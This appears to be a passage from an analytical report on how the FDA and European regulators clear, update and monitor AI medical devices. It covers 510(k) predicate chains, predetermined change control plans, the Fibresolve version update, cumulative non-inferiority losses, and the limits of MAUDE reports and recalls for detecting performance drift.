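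Test sets usually contain far more disease than a clinic sees. The FDA allows companies to add cases so that each important group is large enough to measure. This is sensible because a screening sample with 1% prevalence would need 10,000 people to yield 100 cases. Transpara's reader study had 100 cancers in 240 examinations, though the program is for screening, where cancer is rare. AUC does not change with prevalence, so a clinic could not use the study's gain from 0.866 to 0.886 to predict how many healthy women it would recall.

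A regulator can correct for the effect of prevalence only if it knows where the product will be used. A statement that specifies only "adults" covers both the clinic in the example, where half of alerts are correct, and the screening programme, where one in twelve is. If the statement specifies the patients and the setting, the reviewer can estimate prevalence and calculate how often an alert will be correct. Most of the European statements that van Leeuwen and colleagues collected specified neither.

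The arithmetic is also optimistic because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Windecker and colleagues note that both can change if the patients differ from those in the training data, or if the hospital uses different scanners or newer versions of the same ones. A regulator can adjust for prevalence by calculation, but needs new data to find out whether the 90% figure has changed.

### The defence of the 510(k) route

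Defenders of the route answer that full trials would be disproportionate because most AI devices are low- or moderate-risk aids, a physician still reads every image, and trials are slow and expensive.

Shapiro defends the system in general, comparing it to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones, so the FDA need not examine a familiar feature as if it were new. The alternative, premarket approval, takes far more work. In the 2013 fiscal year the FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals, and it could hardly have handled all the clearances as premarket approvals. Shapiro also argues that the comparison is not a formality, since applications can run to thousands of pages, although FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* puts the average at about 35. In 2011, however, the Institute of Medicine had concluded that the comparison cannot ensure that devices are safe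 and effective, and that the FDA should replace it.

The point about cost applies especially to software. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, concede that a company may have replaced the version under test by the time a trial ends. They add that investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers often pay for cleared devices regardless of the outcome evidence. A company that voluntarily ran a large trial would bear the expense while its competitors sold their products without one.

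The claim of low risk is weaker, because it depends on the doctor continuing to read each image independently. A fracture program that misses a break does little harm if the clinician would have seen it anyway. ScreenPoint used the same reasoning for Transpara, whose label tells physicians not to base decisions on the program alone. Where there is no doctor to catch errors, the FDA has asked for more evidence, as it did with IDx-DR.

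ScreenPoint's own study gives a reason to doubt that radiologists will keep checking the software independently. Working alone, Transpara scored an AUC of 0.887, higher than 11 of the 14 radiologists reading unaided. Radiologists using it averaged 0.886, no better than the program alone. A radiologist who knew this could reasonably start to defer to the software, and would then be less likely to catch the cancers it missed. Its errors would be most frequent in the patients and on the machines that the tests had left out, so the doctor's check would be weakest in the cases with the least evidence.

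A reader study is poorly suited to detecting this. The radiologists used Transpara for a few hundred cases in an experiment, not for a year in a busy clinic. In the 3D study they also read faster with the program, but neither study could show whether the speed was a benefit or a sign that they looked less carefully.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose to spread the cost by collecting evidence in stages. Before clearance, companies would test on varied existing data and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. The first stage would contribute most to meeting the second condition and cost the least, because it uses data hospitals already hold. The final trial may be too small for screening devices, since at a prevalence of 1% a trial of 2,000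 would include about 20 people with the disease.

Part of the industry wants less pre-market review. In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the proposal would have let companies with an earlier clearance add new capabilities without a new 510(k) if they agreed to study them after sale. The change would have affected a field in which the FDA cleared at least 255 AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The Radiological Society of North America objected that prospective trials were still scarce and that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications.

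The FDA refused the exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited differences in performance between devices, the risks of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It added that clearances for similar devices do not remove the need for review. That reasoning also counts against long predicate chains, in which the FDA bases part of its judgement of each new product on an earlier clearance.

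## Changing a certified product under a predetermined change control plan

Harrison.ai's petition would have let some companies add capabilities to their software without prior FDA review. American law already offers a narrower way to avoid a new application. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that lists the changes it plans to make, how it will test each one and what result will count as a pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without asking again. These plans are the main attempt to meet the third condition for scope-limited certification, which is that a maker can change its product without going outside what the regulator certified.

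### Why a change normally needs a new application

As with BoneView, the maker of any 510(k) device must file a new application before making a significant change. The company first judges whether a change is significant, and if it decides that it is not, it records the change in its own files. The rule is stricter for class III devices, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the premarket approval. The FDA judged a particular design on its results, and if the company could alter that design freely, those results would soon no longer apply to the product it was selling.

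In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) counted 53,315 supplements (applications to change an approved device) for 1,678 devices with premarket approval up to the end of 2024, about 32 per device. Since a 510(k) review typically takes more than four months, a developer that retrained its model every three months would still be waiting for one clearance when the next version was ready. Developers have usually responded by "locking" the model, so that it stays as the FDA cleared it and does not learn from later patients.

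### From a 2019 proposal to a statute

The FDA proposed change control plans for AI software in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company does not need a new 510(k) or supplement for a change consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may also require performance standards for the changes, and a warning to users if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The section covers all kinds of devices. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on plans for devices in general among the FDA device centre's priorities for 2026.

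The FDA published draft guidance on these plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The draft covered only machine learning. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the FDA widened the title to AI in general but altered little about which changes qualify or what a plan must contain. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 with the same three-part plan.

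An authorised change control plan is binding on the company, although FDA guidance on such plans is not. If a company departs from its plan, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan opens with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the reason for it. The description also states how often the company expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic updates and versions tuned to one hospital, but it regards automatic updates as more complex and suggests that companies set firm limits on them. It recommends a short list of specific changes because its reviewers have to be satisfied with every change before they authorise the plan.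 If they are not, the company can withdraw the plan and still obtain clearance for the device.

The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a new version fails, the company must record the failure and must not release the change. The one exception is that the company may run the test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when a file was corrupted, but it leaves the company to judge the cause of its own failure.

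In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, because two changes that are harmless separately might cause harm together.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA accepts three broad kinds of change: improvements in measured performance, new or altered inputs (such as images from another make of scanner), and some changes in use, such as tuning the device for a subgroup of patients it already covers. The 2024 guidance uses hypothetical examples to show which changes the agency would and would not accept.

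| Product | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion program for primary care | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Intensive care alarm | Retraining to cut false alarms | A claim to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

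In the alarm example, the company retrains the model as planned and discovers that the model can now predict instability before it starts. Even if the company gained this by accident, it still needs a new application to advertise the ability, because nobody had agreed how to test predictions.

By statute, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA adds that changes should generally stay within the indications too, though it may accept a small extension such as one more compatible device. Its reason is that a reviewer can judge in advance whether a test of sensitivity on more X-rays would be adequate, but can hardly judge the risks of a use that nobody has studied. A company that could widen its device's scope on its own would also be certifying itself. Gleamer could not have used a plan to extend BoneView from adults to children, because the FDA treats patients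 outside the intended population as grounds for a new application.

This limit depends on how narrowly the intended-use statement is written. A company whose statement reads "adults" can plan changes for any group of adults, while a company that named one age range must file again to go beyond it. Vague wording therefore also gives a company more freedom to change the product later.

### What users learn about an update

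The FDA recommends that the label state that the device has an authorised plan. After each update, the label should give the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how the company made the change. It should not describe unreleased changes, since a reader might think they were already in place. The public summary of the device should outline the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks, apart from trade secrets. The FDA only suggests that companies consider whether users can read the new label before installing an update, or refuse the update.

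Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined what the public can learn about the 43 plans they identified. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), 90% had a public list of modifications, but only 74% publicly described how the company would notify users. Of those plans, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on notices in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Just over half used two or more of these methods. Doctors seldom reread the instructions for a program they use every day, so a notice on the screen is probably more useful than a revised label. A hospital that tested the software on its own patients before buying it also needs to know that its results come from an older version.

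### Fibresolve, from version 1 to version 2

Few companies have published what they did under a plan. One exception is IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, software that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish the disease from more than 200 other lung diseases, sometimes by surgical biopsy. In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve through De Novo as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. IMVARIA's own researchers co-wrote the paper.

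Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. The software combines the two models' outputs. If any of the three added inputs is missing, it uses version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 test patients. The FDA's guidance gives age as an example of an input that a company might add under a plan, and Fibresolve's intended use stayed the same.

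IMVARIA trained the new model on the same patients as the old one. It tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres, none of whom were in the training group. Of these, 83 had the disease and 217 had a different lung disease. Surgical tissue was available for about 95% of them, so the diagnoses were unusually reliable.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as version 1, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. IMVARIA also had to show in a non-inferiority test that version 2 did not fall 10 percentage points or more below version 1 on either measure, a margin it had set beforehand.

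| Result in the 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly left unflagged (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients, and the differences between them could be due to chance. On the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind the product is meant for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22. The update probably did no harm, but IMVARIA has not yet shown that it improved the product much.

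The plan also called for comparing the new version with the earlier one in subgroups before release. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did this by age, sex, lung function, scanner and site and saw no sign of a serious loss of performance, but they call the comparisons exploratory because many of the groups were small. Among patients whose lung capacity was still near normal, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. Adding the breathing test did not improve detection of early disease, where an aid to diagnosis might be most useful.

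The test set is the weakest part of the evaluation. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same patients, so it could compare them case by case, which takes far fewer patients than testing each version on a separate group. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and that knowledge could have influenced the design of version 2. The risk grows each time a company reuses a test set. Suppose a company tried 20 new versions, all as good as the old one, on a set like this. Random variation in the measured gain in sensitivity is about 2.6 points here, so if the 20 results were independent, the best would look about five points better by luck alone. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent overfitting to the test set but does not forbid reuse. It also asks how they will keep test data up to date, and the source records for these 300 patients date from 2005 to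 2018.

### How many companies use plans

Most AI devices do not have a plan, though counts of those that do differ. Almarie and colleagues found a plan in 28 of the 168 summaries for devices authorised in 2024. More than half of the 28 were for radiology products, and 17 came from American companies. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists 30 devices with plans among the 295 AI devices cleared from January to November 2025. The consultancy used AI to find them and warns that some figures might be slightly off.

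| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 17% |
| Innolitics | January to November 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5% |
| Carvalho and colleagues | All years to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |

These counts cannot all be right, because Almarie's and Innolitics' figures add up to 58 plans in under two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. Almarie and colleagues read each device's summary, while Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases, and the two sources may record plans differently. The share is low by every count, and there is no clear sign that it rose after the FDA finalised its guidance.

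Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. One likely barrier is that a company has to do the work for a plan before it knows which changes it will want. Another is that revising the plan later usually requires a new application. A company that builds on an outside supplier's model may also not control the changes well enough to list them.

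Companies may also be updating their products and deciding that each change is too small to need an application, so the FDA would not see the changes beforehand. The counts do not distinguish these companies from those that leave their products unchanged, so they do not show how much change happens outside any plan.

### Rules in Europe and among international regulators

The EU's AI Act already applies a similar idea beyond medicine. The provider of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most AI medical devices, must repeat the conformity assessment (the check before sale) after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts this law, which covers many sectors, with the American practice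 of leaving each sector to its own agency.

The EU has worked out less of the detail. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the AI Act leaves unclear what counts as a substantial modification and offers little on how a provider should write or test a planned change. Article 96 commits the European Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. Without them, two notified bodies could accept different plans for similar products. A manufacturer also has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may need a new certificate.

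The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. The document follows the American model closely, with a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment, all within the original intended use. It recommends pass marks that are numerical, statistically sound and clinically meaningful. The forum cannot make law, and it acknowledges that some countries may not accept plans. Others may allow minor revisions to a plan without a new authorisation, where the FDA would usually want one. A company selling the same program in several countries could therefore end up with a different version in each.

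### How small losses add up

Non-inferiority tests allow a new version to be slightly worse than the one it is compared with. Regulators accept this because no test can prove that two programs are exactly equal, and because a small loss on one measure may be worth a gain on another. The danger, as with chains of predicates, is that small losses can add up when the test is repeated with a moving baseline.

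Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and an update is acceptable if it lowers sensitivity by no more than two percentage points. If the company compares each update only with the previous version, sensitivity may fall by as much as 2*n* points after *n* updates. If it compares each update with the original, the total loss can't exceed two points, however many updates there are.

| Update | Lowest sensitivity allowed, compared with previous version | Lowest sensitivity allowed, compared with original |
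|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 80% | 88% |

Among 1,000 patients with the disease, the original program misses 100. After five updates under the moving baseline, the updated program could miss 200 despite passing every test. Under the fixed baseline, it could miss at most 120.

Comparing each update only with the original version also allows a large drop between versions. If the third update raised sensitivity to 94%, the fourth could fall to 88% and still pass, a six-point drop for doctors who had come to rely on the third. Comparing the fourth update with the third as well would require it to reach at least 92%.

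The FDA recommends both comparisons in its 2024 guidance. In its intensive care example, the company measures the loss of sensitivity against the device as first authorised. The FDA sets no maximum margin, and the protection becomes binding only when a company writes it into its plan and the FDA authorises the plan.

The size of the margin matters for Fibresolve because version 1 found only 41% of cases, so a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The fixed target of 30% sensitivity gives some protection, because no version may fall below it. Fibresolve has been updated only once so far, and version 1 was both the previous version and the original, so the published results cannot show whether IMVARIA would use version 1 or version 2 as the baseline for version 3.

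Narrow margins are expensive. When a company tests two versions on the same patients, the number of patients with the disease that it needs is roughly

*n* = 6.2 × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of those patients on whom the two versions disagree and *m* is the margin. The 6.2 comes from the usual choices of a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. If the versions disagree on 5% of patients, a two-point margin takes about 770 patients with the disease. IMVARIA had 83. For an uncommon illness, a two-point margin may simply be out of reach, and the regulator then has to choose between a loose test and no updates.

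An overall figure can also hide a decline in one group of patients. Suppose 80% of patients belong to one group and 20% to another, and an update raises sensitivity by one point in the larger group and lowers it by 10 in the smaller. Overall sensitivity falls by 1.2 points, which is within a two-point margin even when the update is compared with the original version. The FDA asks companies to identify the high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, but leaves the margin for each to be set in the plan.

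For products that write text, the score itself may be unreliable. A company might use a language model as a judge to grade thousands of answers and choose the better version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating such a judge, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selects. If the judge's standards shifted between updates, the company would need to grade both the new version and the original again to compare them meaningfully.

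The baseline can also move when a company returns to the FDA. Under section 515C, a competitor that names a device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This keeps losses in performance under a plan from directly lowering the standard for later devices. But if the company files a new 510(k) for the updated device and the FDA clears it, the updated version becomes an eligible predicate. It could also become the "original" for the company's next plan, so a program whose performance had fallen from 90% to 88% under the first plan could fall to 86% under the second. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes made properly under a plan, but it does ask for a summary of them and for the device's current performance. It could detect the cumulative decline by also asking for the performance figures from the first version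 it cleared.

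## What post-market surveillance detects

A change control plan covers only the changes a company makes. A program can also lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, because a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a different mix of patients. This performance drift can happen even when everyone uses the product exactly as labeled. The fourth condition for scope-limited certification is that somebody detects failures in use and somebody with the power to correct them does so. To meet this condition, device law relies on post-market surveillance, the collection and use of evidence about a product after it goes on sale.

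### What manufacturers must report

Post-market surveillance in the United States is built around reports of individual events. A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors have no duty to report. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. More than 95% of the reports come from manufacturers, according to Regulatory Focus.

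When a company finds a fault that breaks the law or endangers patients, it usually recalls the device. A recall does not always remove the device from use, and for software it is often a patch.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to look for problems. Each must have a surveillance plan, and those with devices above class I must also write periodic safety reports. Great Britain brought in similar rules on 16 June 2025.

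| | Events the manufacturer must report | Time limit | Regular review by the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent risks | No general duty for 510(k) devices |
| European Union | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health | Surveillance plan, and a safety report every year (classes IIb and III) or every two years (class IIa) |
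| Great Britain | Serious incidents | As in the EU | Similar plan and reports |

The European rules suit AI better. They count a deterioration in performance as an incident, and they require manufacturers to report a significant rise in non-serious incidents. The periodic report must also estimate how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often. But the manufacturer writes this report, and for a class IIa product such as BoneView, it goes to the notified body, not the public.

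The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal article on AI in health care). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, listed finalizing it among the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

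### Why a missed fracture seldom becomes a report

When a CT scanner's table jams, the technician sees it at once and calls the manufacturer. But if BoneView leaves a broken wrist unmarked and the doctor also misses the break, the patient goes home, and the bone may heal without anyone learning of the mistake. If she comes back ten days later and a second doctor finds the fracture, the hospital will probably record it as the first doctor's error. The FDA would hear of it only if someone checked what the software had displayed, decided that it had contributed, and told Gleamer, and Gleamer then judged the event reportable.

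It is not obvious that Gleamer should report a single missed fracture. The FDA cleared BoneView knowing that even at the lower cut-off it would miss about one in eleven fractures in young patients, so a single miss is expected. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80% when the patient turns out to be healthy. This is not a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gave 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 had the disease, it would be badly wrong, but no report about any one of them could reveal the error.

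The reports also lack a denominator. MAUDE contains how many complaints a device received but not how often people used it, so 50 reports could reflect a bad product, a popular one or a manufacturer that reports conscientiously. Nor does anyone have to record whether the clinician followed the software's output. Babic and colleagues describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Because the tool harms no one, nobody files a report, and the regulator never learns that it does not work.

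### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). For the 823 devices, they found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes from patient samples, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. According to the paper's text, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but in its table the four most reported product types account for 82%. By either figure, MAUDE contains almost no reports on most of these devices.

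About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions. Two describe deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, and in both cases the family or the company said the device was not the cause. In another case, HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart scan found no problem, but the patient later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts, not the software. The case shows that the system can catch an error when serious harm follows soon and the patient returns to doctors who can compare the two results.

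The reports are also less complete than those for other devices. Of these reports, 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. All 943 omit the location of the event, so an investigator who suspected that a program was failing at one kind of hospital could not use MAUDE to check.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 691 AI devices to MAUDE by FDA application number and found 489 events, all involving 36 of the devices. Some of the other 655 may be very safe and others hardly used, but the data cannot separate them from devices whose errors nobody noticed.

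Some weaknesses, such as late reporting, affect every kind of device. A BMJ study covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, it found that manufacturers filed 71% on time and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a later BMJ study of summary reports, in which a company covers many events at once. The FDA announced the end of one such programme in 2019 but continued to allow the practice through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it wrongly entered several events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

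### What recalls reveal

Recalls are better evidence than single reports, because a manufacturer has accepted that something was wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 to its recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 79 of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. That share is about twice what an earlier study had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the difference may arise because many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two and could not yet have had a late recall.

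The largest group, 109 recalls, was for diagnostic or measurement errors, which is the best evidence that surveillance finds more than broken hardware. But the kind of error matters. Lin and colleagues give the reasons for recalls of 40 devices, including images flipped left to right, doses calculated wrongly, and a viewer that could bring up another patient's scan. A careful user can spot any of these faults in a single case. Only one of the 40 devices was recalled because its software had low sensitivity, the fault that a missed fracture would suggest.

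Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and, on the websites of regulators in 18 countries, the field safety notices that manufacturers must issue in Europe when they correct a product. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). Software without moving parts may fail less often, but its failures may also go unnoticed, and recall counts are not enough to separate these explanations.

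Ren and colleagues found no warning in the public databases, MAUDE and the European notices, for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by product and company name, so they will have missed some.

Both studies examined whether weak evidence before sale leads to recalls later. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, but they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. Ren and colleagues did, and they estimated that devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the risk, with a range from 0.84 to 3.52 that includes no effect. They found a stronger link with problems in how people used the device (3.33 times), though its range also just includes no effect.

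Faults can remain unfixed after they are found. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

### Injuries in sinus surgery

In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of injuries involving AI devices, which Tuoi Tre News also ran as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, when it had been on the market for about three years.

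Before that change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

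The yearly rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in about three years before the change to at least 100 in about four years after it. If the AI played no part, something else must explain the rise, such as many more operations or a greater readiness to report. The number of operations before and after the change would largely settle the question, but MAUDE does not record it. The FDA warns that MAUDE reports cannot establish cause, so the rise justifies only an investigation.

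Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. About 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen concern Medtronic heart monitors that allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one event and that some of the others were data display problems. It would not fully explain what went wrong in each. As in most of these cases, the manufacturer itself judged whether its algorithm had failed.

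### How many cases it takes to see a decline

Since one error proves little, detecting drift means measuring performance over many patients. Suppose a program found 90% of cases when the FDA cleared it, and a hospital wants to know whether it now finds only 85%. The hospital collects patients who have the disease, counts how many the program flagged, and raises an alarm if the share is too low to put down to chance. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is about

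*n* = (*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₀ is the original sensitivity and *p*₁ the lower one. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, in a one-sided test that looks only for a fall. Setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a fall that has really happened. With these figures,

*n* = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 252.

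An unchanged program would miss about 25 of the 252 cases, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 85% would miss about 38. The hospital would raise the alarm at 34 misses. If 5% of the people scanned have the disease, the hospital would need about 5,000 scans to collect 252 cases.

| Fall in sensitivity | Patients with the disease needed | Scans needed if 5% have it | Scans needed if 1% have it |
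|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 70 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,470 | 29,400 | 147,000 |

A hospital that scans 100 patients a week would take almost a year to notice the five-point fall and more than five years to notice the two-point one. Even a fairly strict margin in a change control plan would allow a two-point loss at each update, so a small hospital could not expect to detect such a loss from its own records before the next version arrived.

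Finding out which of the 5,000 patients had the disease is harder than collecting their scans. The hospital has to include the patients the program cleared, who would number about 4,300 if specificity is 90%, and most of them will have no further test. A hospital that follows up only the flagged patients won't find the cases the program missed. It could compare the program's results with the radiologists' final reports, but if the radiologists had seen the program's output, their agreement with it would be weak evidence that it was right.

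A cheaper method is to monitor only the program's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags. With 5% prevalence and 90% specificity, the program flags 14% of scans when its sensitivity is 90%, and 13.75% when its sensitivity is 85%. A fall in prevalence from 5% to 4.7% would produce about the same change. Monitoring the alert rate can therefore reveal a scanner that sends unreadable images or a sudden change in the patients, but the rate would hardly change if the program began to miss one more case in twenty.

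The calculation also assumes that the hospital tests once. If it ran a separate test of this kind each quarter on an unchanged program, it would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would lower that chance but require more cases.

Hospitals can reach the required sample size sooner by pooling their data, but pooling can hide a failure at one site. If one of ten equal-sized hospitals installs a new scanner that cuts the program's sensitivity there from 90% to 80%, sensitivity across the group falls by only one percentage point. Detecting that drop takes about 5,700 patients with the disease, or 570 per hospital, whereas the hospital with the new scanner could detect its own drop with 70. Pooled monitoring therefore works for faults in the software itself, which affect every hospital, but each site's data must be analysed separately to find faults in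 how the software works with that hospital's patients or machines.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report substantial changes in training data or conditions of use to the FDA every quarter, and check performance at the same time. They distinguish two causes of drift: covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes, and concept drift, in which the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Quarterly reports would give the regulator a reason to re-examine a product before anyone is harmed. For most products, though, a quarter's data from one hospital is too little to measure a modest fall in sensitivity, so the reports would have to combine data from several sites or quarters.

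### Who should do the measuring

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that companies test many of these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. It asked what people measure, where the data come from, what triggers further review, how they respond to a decline, how users' habits affect performance and what obstacles they face. It particularly wanted to hear about methods already working at scale. The document proposed no policy. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and four months later the FDA cited the limits of monitoring after sale as one reason for refusing Harrison.ai's petition. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) invited comments on monitoring again, this time for devices that use generative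 AI.

Hospitals have resisted doing the work themselves. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups were pressing the FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers do know their models best, and a company with customers in 200 hospitals can see patterns that no single hospital can. But the company does not hold the biopsy results, later scans or records of return visits that show which patients had the disease. It can calculate a false alarm rate or sensitivity only if hospitals supply those records. Making developers responsible would shift the cost of the analysis to them, but hospitals would still have to collect much of the data.

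In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute think tank, Coleman (2025) shares this concern about burden, arguing that few hospitals will monitor devices if the work demands too much of staff. He would limit monitoring to AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose errors could cause patients meaningful harm, and leave the rest to the general safety processes that already cover medical devices. The sample sizes support part of his case, since confirming the diagnoses of thousands of patients for every product in a hospital would be impossible. A program that measures the volume of an organ for a specialist to check also warrants less of this effort than one that decides who sees a doctor.

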